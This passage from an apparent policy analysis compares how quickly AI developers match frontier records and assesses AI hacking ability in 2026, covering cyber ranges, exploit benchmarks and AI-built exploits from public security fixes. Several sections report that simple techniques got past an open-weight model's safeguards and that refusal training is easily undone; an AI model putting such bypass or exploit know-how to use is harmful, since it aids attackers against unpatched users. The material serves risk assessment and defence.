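Followers also learn from the leaders' research, which Epoch AI says spreads as researchers gossip, move between companies and reconstruct methods from public hints. But Epoch AI doubts that this favors followers enough to offset a tenfold difference, because the leaders learn from published work too. Companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more computing on experiments than on final training runs. They would need far fewer experiments if they could copy a finished method.

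By this reasoning, the gap would widen if the leaders' relative advantage grew. Epoch AI thinks this could happen over the next few years, because export controls limit Chinese companies' access to chips while American companies build much larger data centers. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

### How long a record lasts among closed rivals

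The leading closed developers have similar resources, so they should catch up with one another faster than open-weight developers catch up with them. The table shows how long each new record on the ECI stood before another developer reached it, and how long before an open-weight model did. The scores and release dates are from Epoch AI and run to mid-August 2026. It leaves out two minor updates by OpenAI, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro.

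| Record | Score | Released | Next developer to reach it | First open-weight model to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.7 | December 17, 2024 | Google, 104 days | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 220 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | March 31, 2025 | OpenAI, 16 days | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 116 days |
| o3 | 147.1 | April 16, 2025 | Google, 216 days | Kimi K2.5, 286 days |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | August 7, 2025 | Google, 103 days | GLM-5.1, 243 days |
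| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | November 18, 2025 | OpenAI, 23 days | Kimi K3, 240 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | December 11, 2025 | Anthropic, 126 days | Kimi K3, 217 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | February 5, 2026 | Anthropic, 112 days | Kimi K3, 161 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | March 5, 2026 | Anthropic, 96 days | none by mid-August |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | April 23, 2026 | Anthropic, 47 days | none by mid-August |

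The median wait for a closed rival was 103 days. For the seven records that an open-weight model had reached by mid-August, the median wait was 220 days. The open-weight figure is longer than most of the lags at release because it measures how long a new record lasts, including records that an open-weight model later passed by a wide margin.

Closed rivals therefore caught up about twice as fast, but they did not usually reach the same level at the same time. Some of the longer waits depend on tiny differences in score. Claude Opus 4.6 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came within two-tenths of o3 after 84. Both would almost certainly count as matches under Epoch AI's lenient rule.

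The two leaders were much closer in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and it scored 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous record. Epoch AI reported on November 17 that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2 (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

OpenAI could not have achieved this by studying Fable 5.2 after its release. Epoch AI suggests that a new training run could plausibly take three months, even for a company that already knows exactly what to do. A match within days or weeks means the second company was already well advanced when the first released its model. Frequent releases also make quick matches more likely. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era.

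### Simultaneous discoveries in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also produced several of the same research results at nearly the same time. In October their models independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponentially long to solve. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the company's model discovered the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

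If that date is right, Anthropic can't have copied OpenAI's published result. Its staff could still have heard a rumor that a refutation was possible, and so known where to direct their models. Lambert writes that people in Silicon Valley commonly discuss their companies' latest technical secrets with friends after work, but no public evidence links such a conversation to Anthropic's result.

On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, with Anthropic publishing first, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that a quantity called the permanent of a matrix can't be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications.

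Two companies are unlikely to finish such a proof on the same day by chance. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI already had its proof, or nearly had it, and published once Anthropic had done so. Scientists have a reason to hurry when a rival is about to get the credit. The matching dates are therefore better evidence of when companies publish than of when their models make discoveries.

Shared tools and knowledge can explain why both companies had a proof. They train similarly capable models on much of the same mathematical literature, and both provided versions of their proofs for Lean, a free program that checks each step. When two models reach about the same ability, the same open problems come within reach of both. Famous problems also attract both companies' attention, so the two are more likely to solve the same problem than if they were choosing among thousands of obscure ones.

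Leaked information would be a better explanation if the two VP ≠ VNP proofs shared an unusual idea that earlier papers did not suggest. Both proofs are public, so mathematicians can check. A similar approach would still be ambiguous evidence if it was the natural one for anybody who knew the literature.

Outsiders can't make that comparison for the weaknesses in internet cryptography that the two companies announced in early December. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that each company found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, so it is unclear whether they found the same weaknesses. A joint announcement also can't show which company was first or by how much. But it shows that at least two developers had this ability before the public knew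 it existed, so the usual measure, which starts with a public release, would have missed the period when only one of them had it.

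## Hacking ability after Claude Mythos Preview, April to December 2026

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before the company announced the model on April 7, 2026. By then, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

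Anthropic attributed these results to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that every other leading laboratory was trying to improve the same skills. Rivals were therefore likely to end up with a similar model even if they weren't trying to build a hacking tool.

Anthropic expected the ability to spread, possibly to people who would misuse it, and wanted defenders to fix the flaws first. It gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. This program, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in free use of the model. Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale. It first wanted to develop safeguards that block dangerous requests and test them on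 a weaker model.

On June 9, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 automatically sends certain requests about hacking to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Ordinary customers therefore did not get the model's full hacking ability. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access with fewer restrictions, which security professionals can apply for.

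### Two estimates from April

On the day of the announcement, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, estimated how soon other AI companies would release models with similar powers. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) paraphrases his estimate as "as soon as six months or as far out as 18", which means between October 2026 and October 2027. The estimate covers closed and open-weight models from any other developer, but leaves open how similar the powers have to be and whether a release to selected customers would count. The question of limited releases mattered immediately, because the same article reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small group of companies.

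Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, made a narrower estimate. He told Platformer that there was "something like six months" before open-weight models would "catch up to the foundation models in bug finding", evidently meaning the leading closed models. After that, he expected every ransomware gang to be able to find flaws and turn them into weapons without leaving traces for the police. His estimate implied early October 2026, the start of Graham's range, although open-weight developers usually catch up later than closed rivals do.

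A commentary in War on the Rocks called Graham's 18 months "an optimistic upper bound". By the summer, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Stamos named only bug finding, but an attacker also needs an exploit, a way of using the bug to make a program do something it should not allow. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes from public evidence that Mythos Preview was a major advance at writing exploits. It is less clear how much better it was at finding bugs.

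At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Better models may not explain all of this increase, because Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching than before, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicized, though recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

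The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the code and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers but said it had not found entirely new classes of flaw.

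Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages at finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were dangerous. Both come partly from its skill at writing exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. If older models were already good at finding flaws, the skill Stamos named, then open-weight developers had less catching up to do there than in writing exploits, the skill that made Mythos Preview unusual.

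### Short tasks and simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. In each of its narrow cyber tasks, which test specific skills, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The easiest tasks suit people with technical training but little knowledge of security, while expert tasks usually require more than ten years of experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

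A real attack requires dozens of steps in the right order, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In AISI's first test, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems.

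These networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones because they have no active defenders and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

To measure progress over time, AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each narrow task. It then calculates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. If the time horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

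$$H(t)=H_0\times 2^{t/d}$$

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. In a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. The research organization METR's results for general software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

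Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI could not measure precisely how much better. Only six of its narrow tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI had no harder tasks to give the models, so it left open whether their results marked the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

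### Was GPT-5.5 a match?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *After Mythos*, a national security policy memo by Rosen and Covino, said that GPT-5.5 had reportedly shown hacking ability similar to Mythos Preview's. Others disagreed, and much of the disagreement arose because there were two versions of Mythos Preview.

AISI's first test used an early version, saved before Anthropic had finished improving the model. The Glasswing partners received a stronger one, which AISI tested later:

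| Range | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, partners' version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | not completed | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 completed the ranges as often as the early version, so people who compared those two could reasonably call it a match. The partners' version did better on both ranges, but ten attempts is a small sample. If that version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally likely to complete The Last Ones, Mythos Preview would still lead by three or more successes nearly one time in five by chance. The corresponding chance for Cooling Tower is about one in ten.

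Some benchmarks also obscured the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because both models scored near the maximum. CyberGym tests whether a model can use descriptions of 1,507 known flaws to crash the affected programs. Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, according to Citizen Hacker's *The Metric*, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The gap is about 20 flaws. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and suspects the practical limit is below 95%.

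To get around this, Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a single scale using much the same method as the ECI. On this scale, the partners' version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with a range of one to five months.

These figures measure distance from a trend line, not the lag between the two models. At the usual rate of progress, the best models would have reached GPT-5.5's level between late June and late July 2026, and Mythos Preview's about four months later, in early November. The ranges overlap, so the true gap could be much smaller, but GPT-5.5 probably did not match the model Anthropic's partners were using.

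The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* disputes that there was a sudden jump. It cites an early 2025 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 87% in early 2026, and notes that Mythos Preview's 93% was only slightly higher. But SWE-bench Verified tests ordinary programming rather than hacking, and a score so close to 100% leaves little room to show a jump.

Both findings could be right. Steady progress in programming could produce a leap in completed attacks, because a small gain in reliability at each step makes a large difference over many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 equally hard steps and one failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 19% of its attempts, and at 98% it will finish about 52%. The steps in AISI's range are not equally hard, so this is only an illustration.

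### GPT-5.6 Sol and other closed rivals

OpenAI came closer with GPT-5.6 Sol. In June it gave the model only to a small group of partners, a restriction the American government had requested, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on July 9, 93 days after Mythos Preview was announced. When a government can ask a company to wait, the measured lag reflects policy as well as the time the rival needed to build the model.

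The most useful comparison is ExploitBench, which covers 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. For each flaw, a model earns credit for up to 16 increasingly serious results. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. This partial credit separates strong models better than a pass-or-fail score would.

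| Model | ExploitBench | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 74.2% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.5% | 28% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% | 36.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored about a point below Mythos Preview on both ExploitBench and CyScenarioBench, a gap that is probably within the margin of error. The ExploitBench scores are from an OpenAI table that Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* quotes. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whole attacks with many stages, and its scores are the share of attempts that succeeded. SC Media reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had surpassed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but it was slightly behind in OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI also says its model needed about a third as many tokens. Anthropic already had the stronger Mythos 5 when GPT-5.6 Sol came out.

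Two outside assessments were less enthusiastic. TheZvi, in *GPT-5.6*, read the system card as showing a substantial improvement over GPT-5.5 that was "still short of Mythos". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the model as only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. Both models solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard short tasks at least once, so those tasks could not show which was stronger. GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of the 11 scenarios in CyScenarioBench, including one that GPT-5.5 had not solved.

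Irregular's newest test, FrontierCyber, is much harder because it uses current products with their normal defenses and no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of its 197 challenges. GPT-5.5 had already found the most serious flaws that turned up, which suggests that it was closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them. OpenAI places GPT-5.6 Sol below the highest risk level in its safety policy because the model could not carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets by itself.

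OpenAI also had a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it released in full in June, but only to verified defenders. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, but this is weak evidence of a lead because scores on the test are so close to its limit.

Some companies announced, without comparable results, that they had caught up. The founder of the Chinese company 360 Security Technology called its system Tulongfeng "China's version of Mythos", and Japan's Sakana AI said its Fugu Ultra matched Mythos Preview. Sakana's comparison covered engineering, science and reasoning, so it is not evidence of equal hacking ability.

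By late July, four publicly available closed models had completed The Last Ones. The best two completed it in six and seven of ten attempts, which matched the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners had received in April. The testers had turned off the safeguards that customers face, so these results show what the developers could build rather than what anyone could do with an ordinary account.

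### Open-weight models in the summer of 2026

Safeguards of that kind stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. In July AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of hacking ability in open-weight and closed models. AISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each. It also ran them on its cyber ranges, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and looked for earlier closed models with similar results.

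| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months earlier | level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | level with Opus 4.5, 5 months earlier | below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months earlier |

AISI summarized the lag as four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025. The new estimate slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On the cyber range The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which had not itself been at the frontier, so V4-Pro's lag there was more than seven months. AISI gives cyber ranges less weight because it has so few of them. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it did not adjust its software to get the best from each.

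AISI warned that the narrower lag it found could not predict whether an open-weight model would reach Mythos Preview's level four to seven months after April. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February, before the large jump. A follower that keeps pace during gradual progress may need longer to catch up after a sudden jump.

Open-weight models were already ahead on price. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts help if a model occasionally succeeds, but are of little use if it always gets stuck at the same step.

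Tests by the security company Semgrep suggest that open-weight models were closer to matching closed models at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Semgrep tested models on a common mistake in which a program fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, while the best result for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was 37%. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that Mythos Preview's real strength was turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that". The test covered only one kind of flaw and did not include Mythos Preview, so it doesn't show whether open-weight models had caught up at finding flaws in general.

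### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service from July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model between those dates and published the results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

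| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly the best open-weight model of the three months after Mythos Preview, but it scored less than half as high as the leaders on ExploitBench. It never achieved the most serious result, which the leaders achieved for about half the flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests.

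Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If one success is the threshold, an open-weight developer had matched Mythos Preview after 100 days. The strict definition of lag also gives 100 days for the average number of steps, because Kimi K3 averaged 17 and Mythos Preview had been the first model to average at least that many. But the early version of Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 had averaged 16, so Kimi K3 was much closer to Opus 4.6, which came out in February, about five months before Kimi K3, than to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April.

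This example shows that a single completed attack is weak evidence of a model's reliability. In ten attempts, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of at least one success, while one that succeeds 60% of the time is almost certain to have one. Both can be listed as having completed the range, though an attacker would find the second far more dependable. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the later steps take longer and need more specialized knowledge, so an average of 17 out of 32 steps does not mean that a model has done half the work.

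The two institutes could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than their estimates for other models. Still, the results on ExploitBench and The Last Ones point in the same direction, and the gap on ExploitBench is far too large to come from ordinary differences in set-up.

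### Had an open-weight model caught up by December?

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. In October it was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's combined hacking scale, at a level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If that lag is counted from GLM-5.3's announcement, closed models reached the level in January or February, around the time of Opus 4.6. If it is counted from October 16, when Epoch AI published the result, they reached it between mid-March and mid-April, a period that includes the announcement of Mythos Preview. The lag alone therefore does not show that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level.

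Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest evidence that an open-weight model had caught up. Moonshot lists it at 74.7% on ExploitBench, half a percentage point above Mythos Preview's score in OpenAI's table. That would make the lag on this test 211 days (almost seven months) for the published weights and 199 days for Moonshot's own service.

The two scores come from different companies' tests, which weakens the comparison. Claude Fable 5.1's score on one benchmark had differed by more than 12 points between testers, so a lead of half a point means little. But Kimi K3 had scored 42 points below Mythos Preview in July, and a difference in set-up is unlikely to explain most of the improvement since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro was probably about as good as Mythos Preview at developing exploits for known flaws in one browser component.

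ExploitBench doesn't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro could complete a long attack as reliably as Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. The best open-weight result in AISI's published tests from July was Kimi K3's single success on the easier of the two. An open-weight model had therefore probably reached Mythos Preview's level on one important benchmark by December 2026, but a match in overall hacking ability remained unproven.

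The leading models had also improved. In Moonshot's own table, Claude Fable 5.1 scored more than eight points higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench.

### Removing hacking material from training

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled the share of points it missed. The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

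Without the filter, the score would have risen by 57.5 points. The filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Points near the top of a scale are harder to gain, so it may be fairer to compare the odds of success on a logarithmic scale, like the one UK AISI and CAISI use. On that scale, the filter removed about a quarter of the improvement. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after Kimi K3. If the improvement was steady over that time, the filter set Moonshot back by roughly two to four weeks.

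The effect was probably limited because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming and reasoning. A developer can delete descriptions of attacks from the training data, but a model that can find mistakes in a large program will also find some that an attacker could use. Moonshot could not remove that skill without making the model worse at repairing software.

Publishing the weights could also let other people restore the missing knowledge by training the model further on the kind of material that Moonshot removed, though few have the hardware to retrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a weaker barrier for open-weight models. AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo this training easily. In AISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally, and a few repeat attempts got past those refusals.

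## From test scores to real attacks

Moonshot's filter made Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly worse at hacking, but the number of successful attacks depends on more than a model's skill. An attacker also needs access to the model and a target with an unpatched security flaw. Two models with the same hacking score have shown equal ability only under test conditions, which differ from those of real attacks.

### What hacking tests leave out

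Some omissions make a model look more dangerous than it is, and others make it look less dangerous:

| Missing from most tests | Effect on the estimate of real danger |
|---|---|
| Defenders who notice and respond | too high |
| Protections such as a browser's sandbox | too high |
| Finding targets and avoiding detection | too high |
| Human operators and specialized tools | too low |
| Larger computing budgets | too low |
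| The chance to try many targets | too low |
| Campaigns that last for weeks | could be either |

On AISI's undefended ranges the model can continue to step 32, but a company's security team might lock an intruder out after five steps. In an earlier project with Mozilla, Anthropic found that Claude's exploits for Firefox worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's usual protections. The most important missing protection was the sandbox, which limits what a compromised web page can do to the rest of the computer.

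An exploit is also only part of an attack. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which take time and money.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a spring 2026 briefing from the think tank IAPS, argues that test results are nevertheless a lower bound on what attackers can achieve with a model. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' results on AISI's ranges by up to 59%, and a well-funded attacker can pay for more than that. Attackers can also build software to keep a model on track, and can step in themselves when it gets stuck.

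A success rate per attempt is also a poor guide to what an attacker with many targets could achieve. Suppose a model can break into 1% of the networks it tries. It would have about a 90% chance of failing every attempt in a test with ten attempts. If it tried the networks of 1,000 companies, it would break into about ten.

Long campaigns are harder to judge. IAPS notes that earlier models lost track and repeated failed approaches as an attack got longer, so a good result on a 20-hour range may not carry over to an operation of several weeks. But a real attacker can wait for an employee to make a mistake or a new flaw to appear, which isn't possible on a range.

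A model can help a criminal before it can complete a range by itself. IAPS describes a case from early 2026 in which one person reportedly used AI to automate parts of an attack on nine government bodies in Mexico. Within two months, the hacker had broken into hundreds of internal servers and copied hundreds of millions of records about citizens. At that time, no model had completed The Last Ones, AISI's company-network range.

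### Who can use the model, and at what cost

By September 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was close to Claude Mythos Preview on at least one hacking test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The models differed much more in access, since Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, while anyone could download GLM-5.3.

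AISI points out that once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer watch for misuse or improve the safeguards on every copy. But published weights also help defenders, who can run the model on their own machines without sending confidential code to another company.

Closed access does not prevent all misuse. IAPS reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude in 2025 to automate 80 to 90% of an operation. But safeguards do limit what an ordinary customer can do. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, but other evidence supports this finding. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking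 threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easily they could get around the restrictions of GLM-5.3's predecessor.

The price advantage of open-weight models on AISI's ranges also holds for its narrow cyber tasks. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
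|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

For $1,000, an attacker could complete 80 of the tasks in the second row with Opus 4.5, or about 3,570 with V4-Pro. The comparison leaves out harder tasks, where a cheap model may fail repeatedly. It also uses the developers' advertised prices, but the real cost depends on who runs the model.

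Price matters most to criminals who attack many targets and earn little from each. An intelligence service trying to hack one ministry would pay $15 instead of 28 cents for a better chance of success.

### From a security fix to a working attack

When a software company publishes a security fix, it also gives attackers a clue to the flaw. Until users install the fix, a period known as the patch gap, attackers can use the flaw against them. Working out an attack used to take a long time, and few experts could do it. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

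They then measured how much faster Anthropic's models could do it with safeguards turned off. Their first test, in June 2026, used 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs programs on web pages. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Claude Opus 4.8, which was on general sale, produced two. At Mythos Preview's speed, an attacker could have had the first exploit about 18 days before Mozilla released the repaired version of Firefox.

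The second test used 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview turned eight of them into attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, and no other model did this. The work cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 per success. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, though triggering a flaw is easier than using it to take control of a computer.

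Neither test covered a whole attack. The Firefox exploits ran against one component instead of the complete browser, and the Windows attacks began with the attacker already able to run programs on the machine.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) went further in October. With four colleagues at Epoch AI, they gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each new version of Firefox came out. The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. The attacks worked on the complete browser and could read a file from the computer of anyone who opened a web page. Each took up to 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing to develop, and the fastest took 12 hours.

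The $1,000 is the cost of repeating the attack after the preparation is done. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

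They also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome browser, without success. GLM-5.3 may be too weak for this, or the researchers may not have found the best way to use it. Kumari reports that a smaller version of the model built a working Chrome exploit for $20.40 in one of Anthropic's tests, but it used flaws that were already public. Such an exploit threatens only people who are late to update.

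### How much time defenders have left

A defender needs the fix to reach users before the attack does. For the Firefox fixes in Anthropic's test, the median wait between a fix becoming public and its release to users was 19 days. An attacker who needed 30 days to turn the public fix into an attack would be 11 days too late if every user updated at once, but one who needed two days would have 17 days to attack before anyone could install the update.

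Most organizations then add a delay of their own. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's enrolled devices, and doesn't force a restart until day 11. The median time to install a fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as cited by the security company Tenable. Factories and utilities are often slower because they can't easily stop their equipment. In a survey cited by IAPS, only 15% of organizations with industrial control systems installed fixes at least monthly.

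These delays reduce the value of a head start. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws before attackers had a similar model, according to Fasano and colleagues. But finding a flaw protects users only after they install the fix, and until then the fix can help an attacker. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. That is about a third of the median time organizations take to install a fix.

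Browser makers have started to respond, with Firefox and Chrome now releasing updates every week. Thomas reports in *Firefox* that Mozilla also plans to publish fixes for different layers of the browser's defenses at different times, so that an attacker who needs two flaws is less likely to find clues to both at once.

Some real attacks are already as fast as the experiments. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it was disclosed, and a flaw in another tool, Marimo, less than ten hours after disclosure. These attacks were unusually quick, and their speed alone doesn't show that AI was responsible.

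### Exploited flaws in 2026

If AI had already made attacks much more common, the number of exploited flaws should have risen sharply. The number of recorded flaws did rise sharply. The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open* (2026) quotes the researcher Jerry Gamblin, who calculated that the public list of software flaws took 18 and a half years to reach 100,000 entries. In 2026, adding another 100,000 took 322 days.

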